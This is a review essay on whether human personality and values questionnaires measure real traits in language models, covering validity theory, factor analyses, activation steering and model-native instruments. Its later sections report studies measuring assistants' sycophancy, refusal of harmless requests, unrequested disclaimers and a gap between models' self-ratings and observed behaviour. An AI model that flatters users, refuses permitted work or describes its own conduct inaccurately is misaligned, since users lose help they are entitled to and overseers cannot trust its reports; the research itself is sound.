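The argument's definition of measurement comes from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004). It says a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it "causally produce variation in the measurement outcomes". Denny Borsboom's earlier doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that nobody can measure something that doesn't exist, and that if an attribute exists but has no effect on the scores, the test measures something else or nothing.

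This account conflicts with Cronbach and Meehl's, in which a construct gets its meaning from a nomological net. Borsboom thinks their approach confuses meaning with reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different meanings but both refer to Venus. Similarly, a net can give the word "agreeableness" a meaning without showing that the word refers to anything real.

Borsboom and colleagues also want researchers to study how an attribute affects test scores, instead of how it relates to other attributes. Serapio-García and colleagues mostly reported correlations between tests, which would not be enough by that standard. The differences between their scores came from the prompts, so a defender of the causal account could say that the tests measured the personality described in each prompt and not the model's own.

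*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) applies the causal account to models. Researchers who give a model a human questionnaire assume that the trait exists in the model and that the questionnaire measures it there as it does in people. The scores can't confirm either assumption, because a model will always generate some response and researchers can average any set of numbers. For example, a model's average score for psychopathy doesn't show that the model has any psychopathy.

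Peereboom and colleagues also compared the factor structure of models' answers with that of people's, but they don't think such a comparison can establish that a test measures a trait. A common factor makes it more plausible that the test measures one thing, but researchers still need a theory that gives them reason to expect the trait. Psychologists struggle to provide such a theory for people, and none exists yet for machines.

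### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers make an "ontological error" (an error about what exists) when they treat a model's score on a human test as a measurement of the human trait without validating the test again for models. The paper compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died.

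The example is persuasive because everyone knows that a robot arm has no heart. Nobody knows in the same way that a model has no agreeableness, so the example illustrates the error without showing that personality researchers have made it. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that "we cannot prove that LLMs lack personality", so their charge, despite its name, is mainly about a lack of evidence.

A stronger argument is that a personality test is calibrated for a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Psychologists choose a set of traits, write items for each one, collect answers from a sample of that population, and use factor analysis to estimate the loadings, which measure how strongly each item relates to each trait. They then revise the items and repeat the process. Young children could take the SAT, an American college admissions test, but their scores would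 not mean what an older teenager's do. With language models, the loadings might differ, or the set of traits might itself be wrong, since psychologists derived it from the behaviour of people with bodies and social lives.

Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", from a revised version of the BFI. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of .60 on openness, so the trait explained about 36% of the variance in the answers (.60 squared). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was .25, so the trait explained about 6%.

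GPT-4 could have a very stable level of openness despite the low loading. The 470 people differed in how open they were, whereas the 100 runs used the same model and instructions and differed only because the model chose its answers partly at random. If GPT-4's openness were completely fixed, it couldn't explain any differences between runs. Sühr and colleagues note that they also failed to find invariance when they varied the prompts with personas, which avoids this problem.

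Critics are also right that similar average scores are poor evidence of a shared trait. In one reference sample, the human averages for the Big Five were between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. These are close to 3, the score a respondent gets by picking the same number for every item when half the items are reverse-keyed. A study could therefore easily find a "human-like" average whether or not the model had the trait.

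### Six characteristics of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) argue that models lack personality. They list six characteristics that psychologists commonly use to define personality traits, then review the research on whether models' answers to Big Five tests have these characteristics.

| Characteristic of human traits | Why Zierahn and colleagues judge it unmet |
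|---|---|
| Internal: rooted in a person's thoughts, feelings and experience | Some studies find coherent answers, but others find that answers change with the test format and may only reflect which words are probable |
| Stable over time | There is little research, and its results conflict |
| Consistent across situations | Scores change with the wording of the prompt, the assigned persona and the conversation partner |
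| Different between individuals | Most models give a similar, socially desirable profile, with high agreeableness and low neuroticism |
| Relevant to behaviour | Prompted traits affect what models write, but self-reported traits do not consistently predict behaviour such as honesty |
| Useful as a summary of behaviour | The Big Five came from words for describing people, many items do not apply to models, and models often refuse to answer |

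Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models do not fully meet any of the six criteria and that the tests do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality. Some of their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. They call the research on stability over time "insufficient and inconclusive" and describe the findings on behaviour as mixed. Such evidence supports the weaker claim that nobody has shown that models have personality traits, but not the claim that they lack them. The same group has since collected data on some of these questions for *Personality Without Persons?* (2026).

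Some of the other evidence that models are inconsistent across situations can be interpreted another way. Zierahn and colleagues count it as inconsistency when a model adopts whatever personality a prompt requests. But a person who follows an instruction to act rudely still has a personality, so a fair comparison would give people the same instructions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits*, found that models' scores varied significantly more than people's across repetitions of the same questionnaires. Models also answered inconsistently when the researchers reworded the items. The researchers concluded that a model's traits depend on its input and are not fixed in the way human traits are. Schroeder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models'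 answers also diverged from people's when a small change in wording greatly changed the meaning, even for Centaur, a model trained on people's responses in psychological research. These results make it less likely that the same trait causes the answers in models and people.

The claim that models barely differ from one another is more doubtful. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 models and found large differences, even between models from the same company. But a single dimension, spanning tests of empathy, mindfulness, emotion regulation and personality, explained 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Much of the difference between models therefore did not correspond to the separate traits that the questionnaires were designed to measure.

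### Items about parties and belongings

Many items on human trait tests presuppose a body or a social life. Zierahn and colleagues give the examples "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around". In a person, disagreeing with the first suggests introversion, and disagreeing with the second suggests conscientiousness. A model that answers literally should disagree with both, because it goes to no parties and has no belongings. It will then score as introverted and conscientious for reasons unrelated to either trait.

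A model might instead answer as a typical person would, or read the question about parties as one about how lively its conversation is. Its score will depend on which interpretation it uses. In the factor model, this can produce unequal intercepts. For example, a model that denies having feelings may give low answers to items about feelings, whatever its level of the trait.

Plisiecki and colleagues gave models each questionnaire item with a neutral prompt, then again with an instruction to answer as a typical human. On some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, the models differed from one another much less when answering as a human. A score based on the items that showed this pattern correlated at .864 with the models' positions on the main dimension. The questionnaires therefore seem to have partly measured how readily a model claims to have experiences.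 Social desirability also mattered. In an analysis of people's ratings of the items, it was more strongly associated with the dimension than inner experience was.

It's less clear whether items about specifically human circumstances, such as parties, cause the same trouble. Plisiecki and colleagues had three people rate how much each item depended on such circumstances, and the ratings were almost unrelated to the main dimension (a correlation of −.03). But the raters hardly agreed, so this is weak evidence either way.

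Researchers can reword or replace unsuitable items. *LMLPA* (2024) rewords BFI items about work, thoughts and emotions as questions about how a model uses language. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), which covers conversational agents, drafts most of its 127 items from scratch because many human items, such as "keeps things neat and tidy", did not transfer. Other human items, such as one about finding clever ways to do things, need no changes because a model can do this without a body.

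The objection therefore applies more to particular questionnaires than to the constructs they are meant to measure. But a rewritten questionnaire lacks the human data used to interpret the original scores. Researchers would have to calibrate the new version on both people and models before comparing the two groups.

### Whether a trait needs an inner cause

One reply to the argument is to define personality by what a model does, as Lee and colleagues did for their TRAIT test. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as patterns of questionnaire answers and not traits in the human sense. With either definition, researchers don't need to show that a model has an inner disposition.

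Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that researchers can be wrong about someone's level of a trait only if there is a true level to be wrong about. If personality is just a pattern of questionnaire answers, as the narrower definition holds, the scores can't be wrong, but researchers also can't learn anything from them beyond those answers. Lee and colleagues' definition avoids this problem because it includes behaviour outside the questionnaire, which the scores might not match.

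Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, offers a more general defence. The paper covers capabilities such as reasoning, but most of its argument also applies to personality. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in the relevant ways. Freiesleben thinks it would be too restrictive to stop attributing capabilities to models for that reason, because these attributions help people predict and evaluate what models do. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's approach, and notes that a rich nomological net is easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can give the same model many more tests.

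Defenders of the causal account could respond by looking for traits inside models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, to internal mechanisms, but Freiesleben considers this work too fragmentary to support claims about broad constructs. Sühr and colleagues are more hopeful about testing causes, because researchers can change a model's parameters, training data or prompt and see whether its scores change as a theory predicts. Researchers have much less freedom to experiment on people, so the causal account may eventually be easier to apply to models than to people.

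Psychologists also disagree about whether human traits are causes. Some Five-Factor theorists hold that extraversion causes people to like both parties and other people. *Dimensions of Normal Personality as Networks in Search of Equilibrium* (2012), by Cramer, van der Sluis, Borsboom and colleagues, argues instead that personality is a system of connected feelings, thoughts and behaviours. Its subtitle, "You Can't Like Parties if You Don't Like People", gives an example of such a connection. In a commentary on the paper, Wilt and colleagues (2012) describe this view as reversing the direction of causation.

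If Cramer and colleagues are right, a test of extraversion may fail Borsboom's definition of validity even for people, so failing it would not distinguish models from people. The construct could still differ between the two. If extraversion consists partly of the connections between liking people, going to parties and making friends, a model that does none of these may lack much of what the word describes.

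Even if traits cause differences between people, the usual statistical model doesn't show that they cause an individual's answers. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, differences in intelligence might explain why Einstein would score higher on a test than someone else, but the statistical model treats Einstein's own intelligence as a constant, and a constant can't explain variation. So when Zierahn and colleagues require evidence of internal factors in each language model, they are asking for more than factor analysis has shown about individual people.

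### What a failed test can show

If a human questionnaire fails on a model, the model may still have the trait, just as the sun has a temperature that no laboratory thermometer can measure. Sühr and colleagues accept this, saying that if a test is not invariant between people and models, either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, "if it exists at all".

The claim that models have no personality traits is therefore unproven. It relies on the causal definition of validity and the view of human traits as inner causes, which are both reasonable but disputed. The more cautious conclusion, that human tests have not been shown to measure the same traits in models, doesn't depend on either. Cronbach and Meehl's approach also requires evidence that a model's score fits the same nomological net as a person's. The calibration objection is the hardest to answer, because it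 applies whether traits are inner causes, networks or patterns of behaviour. Psychologists estimated the loadings from people's answers, and only data from models can show whether the same loadings apply to models.

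## The case that models share the human organisation of trait concepts

A language model might learn how human traits go together without having any of those traits itself. A quiet novelist knows that talkative people tend to be energetic, and a model trained on large amounts of human writing could learn the same thing. Researchers who take this view claim only that models have human-like concepts of traits, so they don't need to settle whether models have inner dispositions.

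### How people organise traits

According to the lexical hypothesis, the most important differences between people's personalities end up as words in their language. In 1936, Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed almost 18,000 English words for describing people. Psychologists later picked a few hundred such words and asked people how well each one described themselves or someone they knew. This work eventually led to the Big Five.

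According to implicit personality theory, people have beliefs about which traits go together and use them to fill gaps in what they know about someone they are judging. Someone who hears that a new colleague is warm will probably expect her to be generous too. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues analysed people's judgements of trait words and found two main dimensions, one social and one intellectual, each running from good to bad. Psychologists now usually call them warmth and competence.

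In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that personality ratings largely reflect the rater's ideas about which words are similar, not the psychology of the person being rated. If they were right, shared concepts could produce a tidy factor structure even in human ratings. Finding the same structure in a model's ratings would then show only that the model had learned the concepts.

### Adjectives in earlier models

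Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, looked for the human organisation of traits in DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that can fill in missing words. They used 435 adjectives with ratings from an earlier survey. For each adjective, they gave the model a sentence that used it to describe someone's personality and also contained two blanks, then recorded the 1,024 numbers the model used to represent the blanks. They counted two adjectives as similar if their numbers correlated.

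For 75% of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives, the correlation had the same sign in the model as in the survey. The model's first three factors resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their similarity to the survey factors was .89, .79 and .79, where 1 is a perfect match and .85 is the usual minimum for "fair" similarity. Neuroticism and openness barely appeared. Cutler and Condon took this as a reason to doubt that those two are among the most basic dimensions of personality, but it could also mean that DeBERTa's concepts differ from people's.

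Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, reported finding all of the Big Five factors in newer models. They gave the models 208 personal stories and measured how likely each model was to describe the story's author with each of 100 adjectives. Five dimensions explained 74.3% of the variance, and Suh and colleagues matched each one to a Big Five trait. However, GPT-4 had written the stories to fit preset Big Five profiles, such as "extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable, and closed to experience". Because the stories already varied along those five dimensions, the experiment shows that the models could recognise the Big Five in a story, but doesn't show that they would have arrived at five traits on their own.

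The most informative result may be the comparison between base and instruction-tuned models. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B identified the authors' traits with 79% accuracy, compared with 71% for the tuned version, and base models did better in three of the four pairs. Yet base models failed almost completely in the questionnaire study by Serapio-García and colleagues. Models therefore seem to learn from predicting text how trait words relate to people, before the further training that lets them answer a questionnaire consistently.

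### Comparing 385 traits inside a model

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, made the most detailed comparison so far. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on 1-to-100 scales, such as cowardly to brave. They removed unsuitable scales, such as those about age or hair colour, and used the average ratings of 2,000 characters to correlate every remaining scale with every other. If people rated the same characters as brave and loyal, for example, those traits had a high correlation.

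For the model's side of the comparison, they used activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, has 3,584 of these numbers for each piece of text at each layer, or stage of processing. Researchers can find a direction for a trait by comparing the activations for text that expresses its two extremes:

trait direction = average activation for one extreme − average activation for the other

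Suppose there were only three numbers, averaging (2, 5, 1) for kind responses and (0, 5, 4) for cruel ones. The direction from cruel to kind would be (2, 0, −3). The middle number is 0 because its average is the same for both.

For each scale, Geng and colleagues had another model write ten situations in which people at opposite extremes would act differently. They then told Qwen to respond as a particular character, for example "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". Five characters per extreme each responded three times to every situation, giving 150 responses per extreme. A third model discarded responses that didn't clearly express the intended trait. They averaged the layer 20 activations for the remaining responses at each extreme and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction for each of 385 scales, and they correlated these directions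 with one another as they had the human ratings.

The researchers now had two tables of correlations among the same 385 scales, each with 73,920 different pairs. The Mantel test measures how similar two tables are by correlating their entries, pair by pair. Each scale appears in 384 pairs, so the entries aren't independent and an ordinary significance test would be misleading. The Mantel test instead shuffles the scale names in one table many times to see how high the correlation gets by chance. The real correlation was .77, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close. It was still .71 after they removed pairs from groups of near-synonyms, so the match does not come only from the model treating words like "kind" and "nice" as similar.

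The character names are a more serious problem. For each extreme of a scale, Geng and colleagues chose the five characters whom people had rated highest or lowest, so the human ratings also influenced the model's results. The 385 scales had 3,850 places for characters but used 877 different ones, so each appeared more than four times on average. If the same villain represents both "cruel" and "cunning", those two directions will be similar even if the model doesn't otherwise connect the traits.

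The researchers therefore repeated the procedure without character names, on the 220 scales for which every version of the prompt worked. The correlation with the human table was .635 (40% shared variance), compared with .775 (60%) on the same scales with both names and traits. The names account for a good part of the match, but even without them the model's organisation of traits resembles the human one.

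### Warmth, competence and a test on dialogue

Two dimensions explained 59% of the variance in the model's trait directions. One separated traits such as knowledgeable and precise from ignorant and vague, and the other warm and forgiving from cold and vengeful. These closely match the competence and warmth dimensions found in research on people. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) also found that simple classifiers could detect both in the activations of several models, though warmth was usually easier to detect.

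This result is evidence for shared concepts at a very broad level, but weaker evidence about the Big Five. Two models of personality could share warmth and competence and still divide narrower traits differently, as the Big Five and HEXACO do. But the match doesn't depend entirely on the largest dimension, since the correlation with the human table was still .61 after Geng and colleagues removed that dimension.

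They also tested the directions on a different kind of text. They gave Qwen quotations from 256 characters they had not used to find the directions, measured how closely the activations matched each trait direction, and compared each character's resulting profile with people's ratings of that character. The median correlation was .33 across all 385 scales and .40 across the 195 scales on which the model and people had agreed best.

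Qwen may have recognised some famous lines and drawn on what people write about the character, instead of inferring personality from the dialogue. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because some of Qwen's errors fit the dialogue and contradicted the character's reputation. For example, Aladdin's clever lines made him look studious to Qwen, while people rated him as a goof-off.

Geng and colleagues think any capable system that learns from human language will arrive at a similar organisation. They tested only one model, so this is still a hypothesis. They also didn't test whether Qwen uses these directions when it generates text.

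### Predicting how 816 people answered other tests

If a model has learned how traits go together, it should predict some of a person's traits from others. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From Five Dimensions to Many*, tested this with data from 816 people in China. They gave models each person's answers to 20 Big Five items and asked them to answer, as that person, nine other questionnaires on topics such as stress, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion. The researchers then compared the correlations between scales in the models' answers with those in the people's real answers.

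The two sets of correlations were very similar, with the human correlations explaining 92% of the variance in Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A simpler method that used only the similarity in meaning between items explained 52%, so the model was doing more than matching items with similar meanings.

But all the models exaggerated the relations between scales. Gemini's correlations were about 1.42 times as strong as the human ones, so a correlation of .30 in people became roughly .43. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models leave out the random error that things like inattention and passing moods add to human answers. The models' answers did have a higher average alpha (.87) than people's (.75).

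Random error probably can't explain the whole difference. If two scales each have a reliability of .75, error shrinks the correlation between them to 75% of its true size. Removing all that error would multiply the observed correlation by 1/.75, or 1.33, which is less than 1.42. Another likely reason is that people's resilience also depends on things a short Big Five test misses, such as their health and finances. The model has only the 20 answers, so its predictions follow them more closely than people's real answers do.

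Liu and colleagues also examined the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. These models tended to summarise the person first, for example as sensitive and prone to worry, and then answer from that summary. They relied on the same broad traits as a statistical model trained on the human data (a correlation of .98) but gave very different weights to individual items (.21). One would expect this from a model that has learned what neuroticism generally involves but not which items best predict a given outcome. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but the summaries alone were enough to reproduce most of the human pattern.

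### Concepts, simulations and respondents

These experiments find human-like correlations between traits. Whether these correlations are evidence that human personality tests work on models depends on what varied in the data.

| What researchers are studying | What varies in the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How a model organises trait concepts | Words, stories or fictional characters | Geng and colleagues |
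| How well a model simulates people | The people described in the prompts | Liu and colleagues |
| How models themselves differ in personality | The models | Plisiecki and colleagues' study of 50 models |

An actor can know that anxious people are often self-critical, and play an anxious person convincingly, whether or not they are anxious themselves. Similarly, Qwen could have the same table of trait correlations whether it was usually kind or usually cruel to its users. In the study of 816 people, all the information about how the simulated people differed came from real people's answers.

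Psychologists infer human traits from differences between people, so to establish construct equivalence for models, they need to know how models differ from one another. The results so far suggest that models can organise trait concepts much as people do without differing from one another along the same dimensions, since a single dimension dominated the scores in Plisiecki and colleagues' study.

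When Geng and colleagues told Qwen to show a trait but did not name a character, it failed to act out the harmful extreme clearly enough on 18 of the 54 scales where one extreme was morally bad. It failed on none of them when the prompt named both a character and the trait. They attribute the failures to training that discourages harmful behaviour. Qwen evidently had the concepts it needed to portray those traits, but did not always act on them when given the trait alone.

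A shared organisation of trait concepts helps explain why persona prompts work. It also makes it more likely that a model interprets "considerate" in a questionnaire roughly as a person would. A test of the model's own traits would require at least this similarity in interpretation.

### Whether steering turns a concept into a disposition

Some researchers change a model's behaviour by adding a trait direction to its activations while it processes text, a method known as steering:

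new activation = old activation + strength × trait direction

If this makes the model act in a more extraverted way, the direction must do more than help the model understand the word "extraverted".

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found directions for the Big Five in Llama 3.3 70B using profiles of 406 fictional characters. The directions distinguished well between adjectives from opposite ends of each trait. Steering also changed which statements the model selected to describe itself, from introverted ones such as "I don't talk a lot" to extraverted ones such as "I make friends easily". But it had little visible effect on open-ended writing, and no observable effect on its selections when the prompt described an extraverted character. A direction can therefore track what a text says about personality while having only a weak influence on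 what the model does.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, offer the best evidence that steering can affect behaviour more broadly. They studied an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that distinguished high-trait from low-trait reactions to the same situation. One feature was active in 347 of 500 conscientious reactions but only 31 of 500 unconscientious ones. The difference remained when they reworded the reactions, so the feature wasn't just responding to particular words.

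Strengthening or weakening these features moved the model's choices in the expected directions on TRAIT, the test of everyday situations by Lee and colleagues. It also improved some of the model's social abilities and worsened others, in ways Zhang and colleagues consider consistent with research on people. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the features partly for their effects on the model's responses, which makes these results less surprising, but they did not use the TRAIT situations or the social tasks to make that choice.

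Steering may also introduce associations the researchers did not intend. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the directions for "nervous" and "careless" were similar, probably because writers often describe anxious people as distracted or clumsy. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found overlap between agreeableness and openness, and forcing all the trait directions to be independent made steering much less effective. Frising and Balcells, by contrast, found nearly independent directions, so the overlap may depend on the model or method.

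Steering narrows the gap between concept and disposition by showing that changing an internal state can change a model's answers and some of its other behaviour. This is the kind of causal evidence Borsboom and colleagues ask for. But the researchers create that state themselves. Injecting a calm person with adrenaline can make them act nervously, which tells us something about the causes of nervous behaviour but doesn't show that they have an anxious personality. For a model to have a disposition, its activations would need to stay at a similar position on the trait direction across many conversations without steering, and that position would need to influence its behaviour.

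*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes estimating this position by comparing a model's activations under a neutral prompt with those under prompts that ask for a high or low level of the trait. The resulting score describes the model without a persona, which the earlier experiments did not do. But each model's high and low responses define the ends of its scale. If one model acts out extreme cruelty when asked and another becomes only slightly rude, a score halfway along the scale will mean something different for each. Researchers would still have to calibrate the scores against behaviour before comparing models with one another or with people.

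## The case for constructs derived from language models themselves

The Big Five came from studying how people differ. Some researchers want to study language models the same way, starting from how models differ instead of from a list of human traits. They collect a large sample of what models say or do, score many models on these behaviors, use factor analysis to find which tendencies go together, and only then name the resulting dimensions. This could reveal dimensions that no human questionnaire covers, such as how readily a model refuses harmless requests. It would also answer Sühr and colleagues' call for tests made specifically for AI.

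### Imported and local constructs in psychology

Psychologists face the same choice when they study other cultures. They can import a construct they assume is universal, or derive one from the group they are studying. *Assessing the Nomological Network of the South African Personality Inventory* describes how psychologists in various non-Western cultures developed local measures to rely less on imported ones. Later researchers began to combine the two approaches.

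The Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory, a locally developed test, includes a dimension called Interpersonal Relatedness. According to *West Meets East in a New Two-Polarities Model of Personality*, it covers avoiding conflict, occupying one's proper place and following tradition. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* reports that this dimension also appeared when researchers gave an English version to people in Singapore and the United States, and that it was distinct from the Big Five. An imported Big Five test would therefore have missed something that applies outside China too. But a local construct still needs calibration before anyone can compare groups on it, and the same review found no studies of the inventory's measurement invariance across cultures.

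Animal researchers also use both methods. Some adapt human five-factor questionnaires, while others derive the factors separately for each species, according to *Consistent inter‐individual differences in common marmosets*. *Facial Expression of TIPI Personality and CHMP-Tri Psychopathy Traits in Chimpanzees* describes an early study in which zoo employees and volunteers rated 100 chimpanzees. The researchers found the five human factors plus a sixth, dominance. However, 41 of the questionnaire's 43 items came from a taxonomy of the five human dimensions, according to *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*. With those items, the researchers were likely to find something like the Big Five.

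*Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* uses a later questionnaire, whose items came from catalogues of chimpanzee behaviour, earlier research and expert knowledge. The questionnaire also had six factors, including dominance, extraversion and agreeableness, but "methodical" and "reactivity/undependability" replaced conscientiousness and neuroticism. Its developers checked the factors against separate observations. Chimpanzees rated high in dominance, for example, were more aggressive and less submissive.

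Chimpanzees can't fill in questionnaires, so researchers have to rely on observers. Language models can answer questions about themselves, but those answers are not necessarily a substitute for observation.

### Deriving values from models' advice

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the lexical hypothesis to values. They look for the most important value words in text written by models instead of in a dictionary.

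Ye and colleagues began with three existing collections of model output, including answers to people seeking advice. One language model extracted short statements that expressed a value, such as encouragement to take a challenging course, and another named the values behind each statement. These values, combined with terms from an earlier study, ValueLex, made a list of 1,183 different terms. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent term each time, which left 123.

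For each of the 123 terms, they then wrote a question in which a user asks for advice on a dilemma. A language model judged how far each answer supported or opposed each value, which avoids asking models to rate themselves. ValueLex had instead asked models to list the words that best represented their values. Ye and colleagues found that the resulting list had no close match for achievement, self-direction or hedonism, which are all in Schwartz's theory.

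Ye and colleagues gave each of 33 models 21 different prompts and treated each of the 693 combinations as a respondent. They used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, and kept five factors. They also measured Schwartz's ten values in the same respondents.

| Factor | Value terms with the highest loadings | Strongest correlations with Schwartz's values |
|---|---|---|
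| Social Responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (.645), universalism (.412) |
| Risk-Taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−.779), conformity (−.715) |
| Rule-Following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (.624), conformity (.424) |
| Self-Competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (.655), stimulation (.310) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, reliance on evidence, logic | Universalism (.465), hedonism (−.272) |

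Four of the factors correlate strongly with at least one of Schwartz's values. Rationality doesn't reach a correlation of .5 with any of them. Ye and colleagues interpret this as a difference between models and people, but they didn't measure any people. Schwartz's list has no value for logic or evidence, so people may also differ from one another in how much they value logic and evidence, and the same procedure might find a rationality factor in human writing.

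The prompts also make the similarities hard to interpret. Only one of the 21 was neutral. The other 20 told the model to desire something, such as an exciting life or a stable society, and 19 of these desires come from a later, more detailed version of Schwartz's theory. Much of the variation between respondents therefore followed Schwartz's categories from the start. Risk-Taking, for example, runs from stimulation and self-direction to security, conformity and tradition, and Schwartz also places these two groups on opposite sides of the circle. Suh and colleagues' study of personality had a similar problem, because its stories already varied along the Big Five.

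There is modest evidence that the new system describes models better than Schwartz's does. Its CFI was .68, compared with .56 for Schwartz's four broad groups of values and .23 for the ten separate values. All three are far below the usual threshold of .95. On the RMSEA, the new system did slightly worse (.12, against .10 and .11). The comparison also favoured the new system, because Ye and colleagues derived its factors from the same kind of data but assigned terms to Schwartz's values by similarity of meaning. Scores on the five factors predicted which of two models was safer on a benchmark 87% of the time, compared with 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's system, but the margins of error overlapped.

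### A questionnaire about how assistants behave

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, kept the usual questionnaire format but wrote new items about behaviours on which AI assistants are known to differ. These include agreeing with users to please them, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items describe behaviour rather than feelings, so a model can agree with them without claiming an inner life.

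Of the 300 items, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-keyed, and 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. Contreras gave each item 30 times to each of 25 models from 17 developers, always in a new conversation. The models also took the 44-item BFI.

Factor analysis of the 240 statements led Contreras to keep 100 of them, in five factors:

- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with them.
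- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- **Guardedness:** being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** being original, confident and opinionated.
- **Verbosity:** adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help.

The factors were very consistent. When Contreras analysed the first 15 and last 15 runs separately, the similarity between matching factors was at least .957. Alpha was at least .93 for every factor.

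None of the 25 correlations between these factors and the Big Five was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The largest was .53, between Boldness and extraversion. This is limited evidence that the factors are new constructs, because with only 25 models the largest correlation had to reach about .59 to be significant after correction. The study could easily have missed a moderately strong relation, and Contreras acknowledges that it had almost no power to test individual pairs.

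The list of items also suggests that Responsiveness may be partly a response bias. A model scores higher on Responsiveness by disagreeing with any of its 29 items, even though some of them have nearly opposite meanings. One describes treating instructions as a starting point, and another describes following them exactly as stated. A model that tends to disagree with everything would therefore score high. Disagreement also raises the score on all 26 Deference items, while agreement raises it on all the Guardedness and Boldness items. Contreras accepts that a readiness to agree may have inflated the reliability figures, but reports only small average gaps between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items within each factor. Small average gaps don't rule out large differences between models, however, and factor analysis is sensitive to those differences.

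### Separating wrong constructs from uninformative answers

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) and other studies had already found gaps between models' scores on human questionnaires and their behaviour. The Big Five may be the wrong dimensions for describing models, or models' self-ratings may be poor predictors of behaviour on any dimension. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using only human constructs. Contreras changed the constructs but still had models rate themselves. If the human constructs were the whole problem, the new scores should predict behaviour much better.

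To test this, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor, and collected five responses to each from every model, for a total of 2,500. Three language models rated all the responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. For Guardedness, for example, the people said how much they agreed that the AI "held back from fully engaging with what was asked".

| Factor | Correlation of self-ratings with human ratings | Correlation of human ratings with AI judges' ratings |
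|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed moderately well about how the models behaved, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' self-ratings mostly did not reflect those differences. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

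Noise in the human ratings also lowers these correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together estimates what it would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings)

For Verbosity, the human ratings had a reliability of only .31 and the self-ratings were almost perfectly consistent, so correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between them from .40 to about .71. The other four correlations stay between −.18 and .26. Noise therefore can't explain most of the gap between self-ratings and human ratings, though it may hide a real relation for Verbosity. The Verbosity result is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from −.18 to .70. Self-rated Verbosity also barely predicted how many words a model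 wrote (.12).

The results make it much less likely that human constructs are the only reason for the gap. They don't fully separate the two explanations, because the self-ratings and the human ratings may not measure the same thing. For example, raters judged whether a response fitted the user's situation, while the Responsiveness score came from disagreement with a mixed set of statements. The Verbosity items are closer to what the raters judged, and the self-ratings did best on Verbosity.

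The question format also had a large effect. The scenarios and direct statements meant to measure the same 12 tendencies ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −.067. Questionnaire answers may depend so heavily on the format that neither version measures a general tendency of the model.

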